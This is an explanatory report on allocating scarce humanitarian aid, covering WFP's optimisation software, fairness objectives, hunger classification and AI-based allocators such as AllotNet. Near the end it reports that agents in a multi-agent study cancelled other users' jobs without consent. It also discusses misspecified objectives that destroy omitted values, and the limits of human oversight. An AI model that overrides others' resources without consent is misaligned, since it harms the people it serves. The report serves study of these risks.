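The amount of food *k* that a place needs is then the number of people × the number of days × R_k. Optimus looks for the plan that meets these constraints at the lowest total cost. Staff can add other targets, such as buying 30 per cent of the food locally.

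Planning purchases, transport and handling together can change which food is the best value. In Nigeria, WFP had paid an average of $0.24 per kilogram for wheat and $0.36 for sorghum, so a planner who looked only at purchase prices would have chosen wheat. Once Peters and colleagues included transport and handling, the two cost almost the same, and sorghum was the better value across all nutrients.

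People may not eat the cheapest basket. Sorghum is useless to a family that doesn't know how to cook it, so local staff check each plan and add constraints. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) restates the WFP model with a neural network that predicts how palatable a basket is, and rules out any basket that scores below 0.5.

In October 2015, WFP's Iraq office asked for a cheaper food parcel because it often ran short of money. The parcel it chose cost $11.54 per person a month instead of $13.13, and supplied 1,841 kilocalories a day instead of 1,844. For 800,000 recipients, this saved about $1.3 million a month, enough to feed another 109,000 people. *The Nutritious Supply Chain*, a talk on the project (Fleuren, 2019), includes an $11.35 option that also met the target of 1,800 kilocalories, so the office did not simply choose the cheapest parcel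 that provided enough energy.

### Savings compared with the shortfall

Fleuren, who helped develop Optimus, reports improvements of 15 to 20 per cent nearly every time WFP used it. These figures measure improvement over the plan staff already had, so they depend on how good that plan was. *UN World Food Programme*, an account of the agency's planning and analytics work, puts the total savings at more than $150 million, enough to support two million people for a year.

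Newer tools cover other parts of the supply chain. SCOUT plans where to buy and store food before it reaches the recipient country. WFP credits it with saving $6.2 million in 2024 and 2025, and estimates that wider use could save more than $25 million a year. WFP says Prisma alerts staff to likely delivery gaps and food about to expire.

These savings are worthwhile, but WFP's shortfall in 2024 was more than $11 billion, and $25 million is about 0.2 per cent of that.

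### Smaller rations or fewer people

If the cheapest plan that gives everyone a full ration costs more than the budget, no plan satisfies all the constraints. An optimiser can report this, but staff have to decide which constraint to relax.

By default, Optimus plans food for every recipient. Peters and colleagues base this assumption on the humanitarian principle that it would be wrong to feed only people who are easy to reach. They report that when money runs short, WFP would typically rather give everyone a less nutritious basket than give fewer people a full one.

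A small cut in nutrients can save a lot of money. In one operation, supplying 95 per cent of the required nutrients instead of 100 per cent lowered the monthly cost from $10.8 million to $8.8 million, because the last few per cent required expensive foods. In Yemen, WFP could use $55 million a month to provide the existing basket to four million people, or a basket with 80 per cent of the required energy and a nutrient score of 90 per cent to five million.

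That score is a simple average across 11 nutrients, so halving either the energy or the vitamin C in a full basket lowers it by about 4.5 points. An optimiser set to reach a certain score at the lowest cost will cut whichever nutrients are most expensive to supply, regardless of how much people need them. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and were working with WFP's nutritionists on a better measure.

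Optimus also can't choose the ration size and the number of recipients at the same time, because the food required is the product of the two and the software can't solve problems that multiply one unknown by another. Staff in Yemen instead made a table showing how many people each basket could feed at each level of funding, and left the choice to managers.

Whether to spread food thinly depends on how much good a partial ration does. Suppose WFP has 1,000 full rations for 2,000 people. If half a ration brings 70 per cent of the benefit of a full one, giving everyone half does as much good as 1,400 full rations. If it brings only 25 per cent, the total falls to the equivalent of 500, and WFP would do better to give 1,000 people full rations.

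An evaluation that WFP (2026) presented to its board concludes that the agency spread food assistance too thinly, which limited the results. Some offices cut rations even for households in the two most severe categories of hunger. According to a summary by GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, the evaluation found that WFP often reduced rations or shortened assistance instead of limiting the number of people it helped.

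Other offices have cut the number of people they help. In *The prioritisation challenge in focus*, from A Matter of Priorities, Valerie Guarnieri of WFP recalls that the agency reached 22 million people in Afghanistan in 2022. It later aimed to help seven million, giving priority to widows, children and disabled people, but had enough money to help only three million at a reasonable level.

### What to maximise with a limited budget

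Suppose two districts each have 1,000 hungry people. A full ration costs $10 to deliver in the nearer district and $20 in the remote one. The agency has $15,000, half of what it needs.

If the objective is the number of people reached, any plan that gives everyone something gets the maximum score of 2,000, even if most people receive far less than a full ration. Minimising unmet need, measured in missing rations, avoids this problem. The agency then feeds everyone in the nearer district and has enough left for 250 rations in the remote one. Another option is to equalise the districts' fill rates (the share of need met), as in the equal-fraction rule for the two camps. Each district then gets 500 rations, for a total of 1,000 instead of 1,250.

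Equal fill rates can also waste food without helping anyone. *On the Equity-Efficiency Trade-off in Food-Bank Network Operations* (Firouz, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with five units of food and two agencies. One agency needs four units but can handle only one, while the other needs eight and can handle five. The first agency's fill rate cannot exceed 25 per cent, so strict equality limits the second to two units and wastes the remaining two.

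Firouz and colleagues instead add up the fill rates and subtract a penalty, weighted by θ, for how far each agency falls below the best-served one. In the example, the second agency gets all four remaining units if θ is below 1 and only two if it is above 1. The first agency's fill rate is 25 per cent either way, so raising θ above 1 only takes food from the second.

None of these objectives considers how long people have already gone without food. José Holguín-Veras and colleagues argued in 2013 that planners should minimise the cost of logistics plus *deprivation cost*, the economic value of the suffering caused by going without something essential. This cost rises faster the longer a person waits. A simple formula with this property is

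deprivation cost = e^(b × t) − 1

where *t* is the number of days without food and *b* sets how quickly the suffering grows.

Suppose camp A has 300 people who have gone two days without food, and camp B has 100 people who have waited longer. One truck can feed either camp today, and another will feed the other camp in three days. With *b* set at 0.3 for illustration, the totals are:

| Days B has already waited | First truck goes to | Total person-days without food | Total deprivation cost |
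|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 1,200 | 752 |
| 3 | B | 1,800 | 1,190 |
| 8 | A | 1,700 | 2,858 |
| 8 | B | 2,300 | 2,047 |

A planner who minimises person-days without food always sends the first truck to A, because more people are waiting there. One who minimises deprivation cost sends it to A if B has waited three days, but to B if B has waited eight. The choice switches from A to B when B has waited about 5.7 days. At this value of *b*, an extra 3.7 days of waiting counts as much as three times as many people.

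The answer depends heavily on *b*, which somebody has to estimate, and putting a price on hunger is controversial. The objective also gives a camp manager a reason to exaggerate how long people have been waiting. But counting every day of hunger equally is also an assumption about suffering, and probably a worse one, since the tenth day without food is more dangerous than the first.

Another option is to optimise a health outcome directly. *Food Assistance Delivery Policies on Child Mortality in Northern Kenya* describes a model that chooses monthly orders of US food aid to minimise child deaths within an annual budget. With this objective, researchers can estimate the effect on child deaths of rules unrelated to hunger, such as the requirement to send half of ocean shipments on US-flagged vessels.

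### Equal shares of an uncertain supply

Planners often have to promise people a collection day before they know how much food will arrive. Orgut and Reusken (2026) study this problem in *Scheduling and Allocation of Uncertain, Scarce, Equitable, and Perishable Supply*. In their example, four recipients need 50, 80, 80 and 70 pounds, and 40, 90 and 50 pounds arrive over three days. The last row of the table shows an additional schedule, chosen with hindsight.

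| Schedule | Share of need met | Food wasted | Average age of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone collects on day 1 | 14% each | 140 lb | 0 days |
| Everyone collects on day 3 | 64% each | None | 0.94 days |
| Two collect on day 1 and two on day 3 | 31% for the first two, 93% for the others | None | 0.5 days |
| One (50 lb) on day 1, two (80 and 70 lb) on day 2, one (80 lb) on day 3 | 64% each | None | 0.05 days |

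Under the last schedule, recipients get equal shares of what they need, the food is fresh and none is wasted, but only because it arrives when the planner needs it. Suppose instead that 20 pounds arrive on the first day and 110 on the second. The first recipient then gets at most 40 per cent of what they need. If shares must be strictly equal, everyone else is also limited to 40 per cent, and 68 pounds go to waste. If the planner allows a gap of 10 percentage points, the others can get 50 per cent, and the waste falls to 45 pounds.

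Orgut and Reusken simulated a food pantry serving 20 households and scored each plan by how much food it distributed and how early. Allowing a 10-point gap in fill rates raised the score by about 2 to 3 per cent. They describe the gains from relaxing equality as substantial, but a pantry that values equal treatment might reasonably decline them. Knowing the week's supply in advance raised the score by a similar amount under strict equality, but by less than 1 per cent with the gap allowed. Better forecasts are therefore most useful to organisations that insist on equal shares.

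### Priorities that change with scarcity

Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but in a disaster they switch to treating those most likely to survive. Echenique and colleagues show that such a rule can be inconsistent if the level of welfare determines whether there is a crisis.

In the ventilator example, suppose the two patients' chances of survival are 20 and 60 per cent, and the ventilator multiplies the chance of whichever patient gets it by 1.5. In a crisis the hospital measures welfare by the average chance of survival, and in normal times by the lower of the two chances. It defines a crisis as welfare below 40 per cent.

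- If the hospital assumes a crisis, it gives the ventilator to the stronger patient. The average chance is then 55 per cent, which is too high for a crisis.
- If it assumes normal times, it gives the ventilator to the weaker patient. The lower chance is then 30 per cent, which is low enough for a crisis.

An aid agency could face the same problem if it changed its rule whenever the share of people fed fell below some level.

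The remedy is to replace the sudden switch with a gradual one, and to require the welfare level that sets the rule to equal the level that the rule produces. In the simplest version, welfare *v* satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

which gives v = average ÷ (1 + average − lowest). The worst-off patient counts for more as welfare rises. In the example, *v* is 0.407 if the stronger patient gets the ventilator and 0.391 if the weaker one does, so the stronger patient gets it. If the weaker patient's initial chance were 50 per cent instead of 20, the figures would be 0.583 and 0.628, and the weaker patient would get it.

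Echenique and colleagues also analyse the opposite view, that the worst-off should have more priority as conditions worsen. They point to governments that responded to crises by moving education money towards vulnerable students. UN agencies have similarly concentrated on the most severe needs as their funding has fallen since 2025. The two views need not conflict in a famine, because feeding the people closest to starvation may also save the most lives.

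### How analysts classify hunger

To concentrate on severe needs, agencies must measure severity. For hunger, most use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and catastrophe. Committees of analysts from governments, UN agencies and charities estimate how many people in an area are in each phase. They then classify the whole area by the most severe phase that at least 20 per cent of its people have reached or passed.

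This threshold can distort priorities. Suppose one district of a million people has 190,000 (19 per cent) in crisis or worse, and another of 100,000 people has 21,000 (21 per cent). Only the smaller district gets a crisis rating, so donors who go by the rating will help it first.

Erin Lentz, Hope Michelson and colleagues reported in *Nature Food* in 2025 that an unusually large number of areas fall just below the 20 per cent threshold for being classified as in crisis. They estimated that the official figures left out about one in five people in urgent need.

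One explanation is caution. Analysts often have conflicting data and may choose the lower figure because a false alarm would damage their credibility. Another is political pressure, since governments take part in the committees and may not want to admit to a crisis. A cluster below the line fits both explanations, but it counts against the suspicion that agencies routinely exaggerate hunger to raise money, because exaggeration should produce a cluster just above the line. Researchers could separate caution from politics by checking whether the clustering is stronger where the data conflict or where the government has more influence over the committee.

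Optimus cannot correct such errors, because it takes the number of people to feed as given. If the count misses a fifth of those in need, a plan that leaves them out will still appear to feed everyone. WFP's evaluation found that the agency does not systematically collect data on how many eligible people its programmes miss, and that its offices rarely document why they chose one method of setting priorities over another.

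### The prioritised appeals of 2025 and 2026

Humanitarian aid from the main donor countries fell by 35.8 per cent in 2025, according to OECD figures that Nowak cites. UN appeals that year raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested, or about a quarter. In 2019 donors had covered 64 per cent, according to WFP.

OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, responded by ranking needs within its appeals. It first did so in June 2025, when it told its country teams to start with places where needs were extreme or catastrophic (the top two levels of a five-level severity scale) and to put life-saving aid first. The 2026 appeal again included both a full plan, which sought $33 billion for 135 million people, and a narrower one, which sought $23 billion for 87 million.

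These figures imply a cost of about $264 per person in the narrower plan and $208 for each of the 48 million people outside it. An agency that wanted to reach as many people as possible would have started with the cheaper group. OCHA instead gave priority to people who cost more to help on average, which is consistent with giving the worst-off a higher welfare weight.

Country offices could not freely apply these priorities. According to WFP's evaluation, donors often restrict their money to particular uses, and host governments limit whom the agency can help. The evaluators judged most of WFP's choices appropriate within those limits, but people in the affected communities often did not know how staff had made these choices and doubted that they were fair.

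*Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that aid agencies reached 95 million people under the 2026 appeal. This is more than the 87 million in the narrower plan, but 31 million people with severe needs received nothing, which OCHA attributes to underfunding and lack of access. The number of people reached therefore does not show whether aid went to those with the highest priority or how much each person received.

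For 2027, OCHA is asking for $37 billion to help 148 million people, 13 million more than in 2026. The number in need has fallen slightly, from 239 million to 234 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). Donors have not come close to paying in full in recent years, but even if they did, the plan would leave out 86 million people whom OCHA counts as needing help.

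## AI systems that learn an allocation objective or are handed one

Committees and officials wrote most of the objectives used in food banks, organ allocation and cash aid. An aid agency can instead train a model on people's judgements about who should come first, or describe the task to a language model in plain language. Either way, the objective will probably leave something out, and a theorem from AI research shows when an omission does harm.

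### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- the person is better off whenever any attribute rises
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point nobody can raise one without lowering another
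- the machine's score rises with each attribute its objective mentions and ignores the rest
- the machine keeps going until it reaches the highest possible score, or gets ever closer to it

The best-scoring plan pushes every attribute omitted from the objective to its lowest possible level. If a plan left one above that level, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the objective includes, which would raise the score.

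This is harmless if the omitted attributes matter little. A second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee harm. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If both hold, continued optimisation eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. The first condition holds, for example, if welfare is a sum of separate gains from each attribute, and the gains from an attribute shrink towards zero as more resources go into it.

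Suppose an agency has 100 truckloads to divide between food and clean water, and people's welfare is √food + √water. The agency starts with 20 truckloads of food and 80 of water, and gives its software an objective that counts only food.

| Food | Water | Software's score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 95 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

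The first 30 truckloads that the software switches to food raise welfare, because food was scarcer. The next 30 cancel the gain, and after that people are worse off than if the agency had done nothing. Staff who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective worked. (Welfare stops at 10 only because this formula gives a total lack of water a value of zero, which is far too generous.)

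Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only two of these. Whichever two they reward, total welfare eventually falls below its starting level.

### Changing the objective during use

People can avoid this loss by updating the objective while the system runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra welfare from putting one more unit of resources into it. At the start of the example, food has twice the sensitivity of water, so rewarding food is right. The two are equal at 50 truckloads each, and staff who check after every 10 truckloads will stop there, but no water will be left if they first check after 80.

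The general result is that a small enough rise in the score also raises welfare, provided the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This holds only if the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to improve one in its objective. If the machine might waste resources, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off at once.

Another safeguard is to forbid the machine to change anything its objective omits. In the example, it then couldn't move any water, so nothing would improve. Combining the two safeguards works better. Suppose the agency also has 50 truckloads of shelter materials. An objective that rewards both food and water, with shelter held fixed, leads to 50 truckloads each of food and water, the best possible division. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the machine will always approach the best outcome if people keep choosing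 the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity for the objective to reward and freeze the rest.

These results require people to know how much each attribute matters, including attributes outside the objective. Staff who have never thought about water cannot notice that its sensitivity has risen. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the theorem with proposals to limit how hard a system optimises, and those proposals have the same problem. A limit of 30 truckloads would give the best result here, but only somebody who knew about the water could choose it.

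Several of the model's assumptions often fail in aid. Attributes do not always compete, since food that keeps children healthy may also keep them in school. Constraints can protect what the objective ignores, as the nutrient requirements do in the World Food Programme's planning software. Other organisations can make up for the harm, as other hospitals probably did when some US hospitals declined risky kidneys. The model also has only one person with one set of values, while aid agencies serve and answer to people who disagree.

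### How AllotNet turns judgements into a plan

Nowak designed AllotNet to learn the objective from many people's answers to a questionnaire called Allot. Participants spend about forty minutes on 27 dilemmas about humanitarian aid in which the budget never covers everyone. They choose whom to help, and in some dilemmas they can split the money or refuse everybody. The software scores every option on seven ethical criteria, which Nowak is keeping secret until 2030 so that future participants do not learn how the scoring works.

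The model assumes eight moral types, each with its own weights on the criteria. From facts such as a participant's country, language and response times, it estimates how closely the participant resembles each type. An option's utility is then

u = g₁ × (its score with type 1's weights) + … + g₈ × (its score with type 8's weights) + a small correction

Here g₁ to g₈ measure how much the participant resembles each type, and they add up to 1. The chance that the participant picks an option with utility u is e^u divided by the sum of e^u over all the options. Suppose a participant is 75 per cent type 1 and 25 per cent type 2. Type 1's weights give option X a score of 2 and option Y a score of 0, and type 2's weights do the reverse. The participant's utilities are then 1.5 for X and 0.5 for Y, so the model predicts that they will choose X 73 per cent of the time.

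To plan aid for real households, AllotNet would:

1. convert each household's answers to an intake form into scores on the same seven criteria
2. list up to 81 packages for it, which differ in amount, frequency, duration and whether the aid is cash, vouchers or food
3. predict how each package would change the household's needs
4. calculate each package's welfare, meaning the need it removes, weighted by the learned weights and reduced if the gains are unlikely to last
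5. select the packages with the most welfare per dollar until the money runs out, and put them in a queue for human review

Nowak trained and validated AllotNet only on synthetic people. A program generated 104 million responses from moral types that Nowak had fixed in advance. AllotNet passed all 16 tests, most of which checked whether it could recover what Nowak had built in, and it ranked the seven criteria in the right order. The tests favoured AllotNet because the synthetic people and the model shared the same structure, with eight types who judge by adding up weighted criteria. Real people may not judge this way. The only real answers so far are 206 from 12 people who tried out the questionnaire, and Nowak excluded them.

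### Why the planner favoured small households

In a trial with 400,000 synthetic households and a budget of $12 million, 272,508 households could not afford a basic basket of goods. AllotNet selected 109,650 of them. Of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores, it selected only 384. The other 616 scored just as high and were slightly needier, but their baskets cost a median of $163.34 a month, compared with $105.41 for the 384 selected.

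The moral score never included household size. All seven criteria are rates or similar measures, so closing the same fraction of a gap counts equally for eight people and for two. But cost rises with household size. By AllotNet's formula, a month's basket costs $68.50 for two adults and about $164 for two adults with six children over five. If a package removes the same measured need in both households, the couple's package provides 2.4 times as much welfare per dollar, leaving aside administrative costs. If the planner multiplied welfare by the number of people, the family's package would instead provide 1.7 times as much per dollar as the couple's.

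This is the mechanism in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. An aid agency values the number of people helped, but the objective omits it, and helping more people competes with the measured criteria for the same budget.

Nowak describes three households from the trial:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral rank out of 400,000 | 4 | 281 | 221,544 |
| Share of its basket it cannot afford | 82% | 97% | 6% |
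| Monthly cost of its basket | $78.50 | $271.97 | $106.13 |
| Cost of its package | $125.01 | No package | $40.12 |
| Welfare gained | 0.343 | None | 0.370 |

Household C can already almost afford its basket. Three small payments close its gap completely, so aid to C produces more than three times as much welfare per dollar as aid to A. The planner therefore also favours households with small gaps, although the moral score ranks needier households higher.

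An agency could let the planner choose only among the neediest households. Nowak tested this on 10,000 synthetic households by admitting only the 30 per cent with the highest moral scores. The share of the hungriest households that got nothing fell from 36 to 24 per cent, and the predicted improvement in diet per dollar fell by only about 3 per cent. But with survey data from Kismayo in Somalia, the same rule raised that share from 23 to 38 per cent. Admitting only the top 15 per cent left almost half the Kismayo budget unspent. Neither cutoff addresses household size, because a large family that qualifies still competes with smaller ones on cost.

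### One reward for people who disagree

AllotNet separates people into moral types because a single set of weights fitted to everyone's answers can misrepresent all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for the usual method of training chatbots on human preferences. In that method, people compare pairs of chatbot answers, and software uses the Bradley-Terry model to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. Freedman and colleagues fitted the same model to the public's choices between kidney patients.

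If people disagree for reasons the model cannot see, its scores rank the options by their *Borda count*. This is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against each of the others. Suppose a survey asks about three rules for giving out aid:

- A: the poorest households first
- B: families with children first
- C: families with children first, but only in towns

Sixty per cent of people rank them A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

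| Rule | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learned ranking is B, A, C, which nobody in the survey holds. Most people prefer A to B, and A would have come first if the survey had left out C. Whoever writes the questions can therefore change the winner by adding an option that everyone ranks below B.

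Participants can also change the result by lying. If everyone in the majority claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50, and A wins with 60. A survey of people's values thus gives them a reason to misreport, much as a camp has a reason to inflate its headcount.

Comparisons also don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants that learns whether to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80 per cent of users with high incomes, who find it a nuisance, and +20 to everyone else. The average benefit is 3.2, but 80 per cent of users prefer to see something else, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out.

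Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The usual method still ranks options correctly when people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every option. That assumption is reasonable when the disagreement comes from careless mistakes, but not when it arises because only some people need a grant.

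### Ways to handle disagreement

One remedy is to ask people how much each option is worth to them and average the answers. The assistant would then mention the grants. But people could exaggerate, and a few participants with extreme views could outweigh everyone else.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of scores for each option, where a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the content of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone, 77 per cent for the harmlessness ratings alone, and only 53 per cent for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data suggests that the model lacked information that mattered to the ratings.

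They then made the scoring more cautious by judging each answer near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, ordinary scoring rated the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts, compared with 13 per cent for the best cautious version. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. Estimating ranges without using them cautiously increased the share of prompts where the harmful answer was rated higher to between 30 and 32 per cent.

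In aid allocation, this kind of caution would favour rules that few people strongly reject. It could also work against the Pell Grant information, because an option that greatly helps a minority and slightly annoys everyone else looks disputed.

Unlike a range of scores, AllotNet's separate types show who disagrees and about which criteria. Its planner still needs a single set of weights to compare packages, so somebody has to decide how much each type counts, but officials can see and debate that decision. The types may also be hard to estimate. Nowak expects only several thousand real comparisons from each part of the sample, too few for the neural network in AllotNet's choice model, and plans to compare AllotNet with a simpler statistical model.

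An agency that is unsure whether it has combined people's views correctly could also use those views only to break ties, as Freedman and colleagues did.

### Language models as allocators

An agency that gives an allocation task to a language model may never write down an objective, but the model's choices still imply one. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models to divide indivisible items among people, sometimes with money to even out the shares. Unless told to be fair, the models tended to maximise total welfare.

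When the models' choices did reflect fairness, they more often chose *envy-free* divisions, in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. Suppose Ann values a tent at 9 and a stove at 1, while Ben values the tent at 4 and the stove at 6. If Ann gets the tent and Ben the stove, neither envies the other, although Ann's share is worth 9 to her and Ben's is worth only 6 to him. People in earlier experiments often cared more about making those values equal, whereas the models accepted large gaps between them.

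Telling a model to ensure fairness could change its choices, but giving it the persona of someone who cares about a particular kind of fairness did not reliably make it apply that kind.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) gave models sole control of scarce resources in a long simulation. It measured efficiency by the return on the resources and fairness by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Many models strongly favoured efficiency. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it allocated resources, so an agency cannot choose a model by its general benchmark scores alone.

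Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may make different choices, but leaving the objective unstated is still a risk. In the earlier example of two camps, telling a model to "be fair" would not settle whether camp A should get four trucks, which feeds an equal fraction of each camp, or six, which gives the largest product. An agency that wants its priorities to change with scarcity would have to state that too. Before relying on a model for larger problems, an agency could test it on small ones like this, where staff can work out what each objective implies.

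### When participants use AI too

Recipients and intermediaries can also use AI to respond to an allocation rule. In the model behind the Kenyan phone-use experiment, an AI assistant that halved the cost of faking a behaviour would double the distortion.

This would do the most harm if only better-off applicants had good AI assistants, because they would increasingly receive aid that would otherwise have gone to poorer applicants. Keeping a formula secret might also protect it less well, because software could compare many applicants' results and work out which answers help.

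AI could also help participants who are at a disadvantage because they lack staff time. Small food pantries miss Feeding America's offers when nobody is free to check for them. An AI agent could watch for offers and accept the ones the pantry can use, although the pantry would still need someone with a van to collect the food. A small food bank could also use an agent to follow prices in the main auction.

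When every user has a separate agent, however, the agents may coordinate badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single agent that served all the users, testing up to five recent models in 77 scenarios with a shared resource. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
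|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic appointments | GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |

The figures for the computing budget and the software queue are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are shares of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs, in scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

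Of these settings, the clinic is the most similar to aid allocation. Its calendar was full, so an agent could help an urgent patient only by moving a routine patient's appointment to another time. For 80 per cent of the patients Opus 5 failed in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so a lack of information was usually not the problem. The agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment.

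Selfishness does not explain most of the shortfall. In the computing task, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen. But GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so an allocator that measured only the total would count the interference as an improvement.

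Better instructions removed much of the problem. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on facts from any caller, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The single agent without these instructions succeeded in 84.3 per cent. In the computing task, adding a lead agent helped at every team size.

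These results are not enough reason for an aid agency to centralise every decision, because the single agent received each user's request directly and no user had a reason to lie to it. A real allocator often lacks information that participants have, and an auction like Feeding America's lets them act on that information without negotiating with one another. The study is stronger evidence against letting participants' agents divide a scarce resource through messages alone.

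### What human reviewers can catch

Nowak's main safeguard is that AllotNet may build a queue for people to review but may not reject anyone. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act also requires effective human oversight of systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The Act clearly covers a charity that ranks people for its own aid only if the charity acts on behalf of a public authority, but Nowak intends AllotNet to meet the same standard.

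A rule against automatic rejection offers little protection when the money runs out. In the AllotNet trial, 162,858 households that could not afford the basket received no package. The software had not rejected them, but they could get one only if a reviewer moved them ahead of another household.

Nowak does not treat human oversight as a guarantee, citing Ben Green's finding that oversight policies often fail in practice. One obstacle is the workload. At five minutes per household, reviewing all 109,650 selected households would take about 9,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for five people.

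Even careful reviewers could miss the bias against large families if they looked only at the queue. Every household in it has some need, and nothing in an individual file shows that a needier family lost its place because its basket cost more. Reviewers can see the pattern only by comparing the selected households with those left out. They could start with the 616 high-scoring households that received nothing, whose files would take about 51 hours to review.

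They would also need the right explanation. AllotNet's moral weights fit in a table of 120 numbers, so a reviewer can see why a household ranks high on need. But whether the household gets a package also depends on costs and on the effects of aid, which a neural network with 12,677 parameters predicts, and the table shows neither. For household B, the useful explanation is that its basket costs three and a half times as much as A's and that the objective gives no credit for helping more people.

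A reviewer who understands this can move B up the queue, but with a fixed budget, other households then lose their packages. The next run will also leave out large families again. Correcting the bias requires someone with the authority to change the objective.
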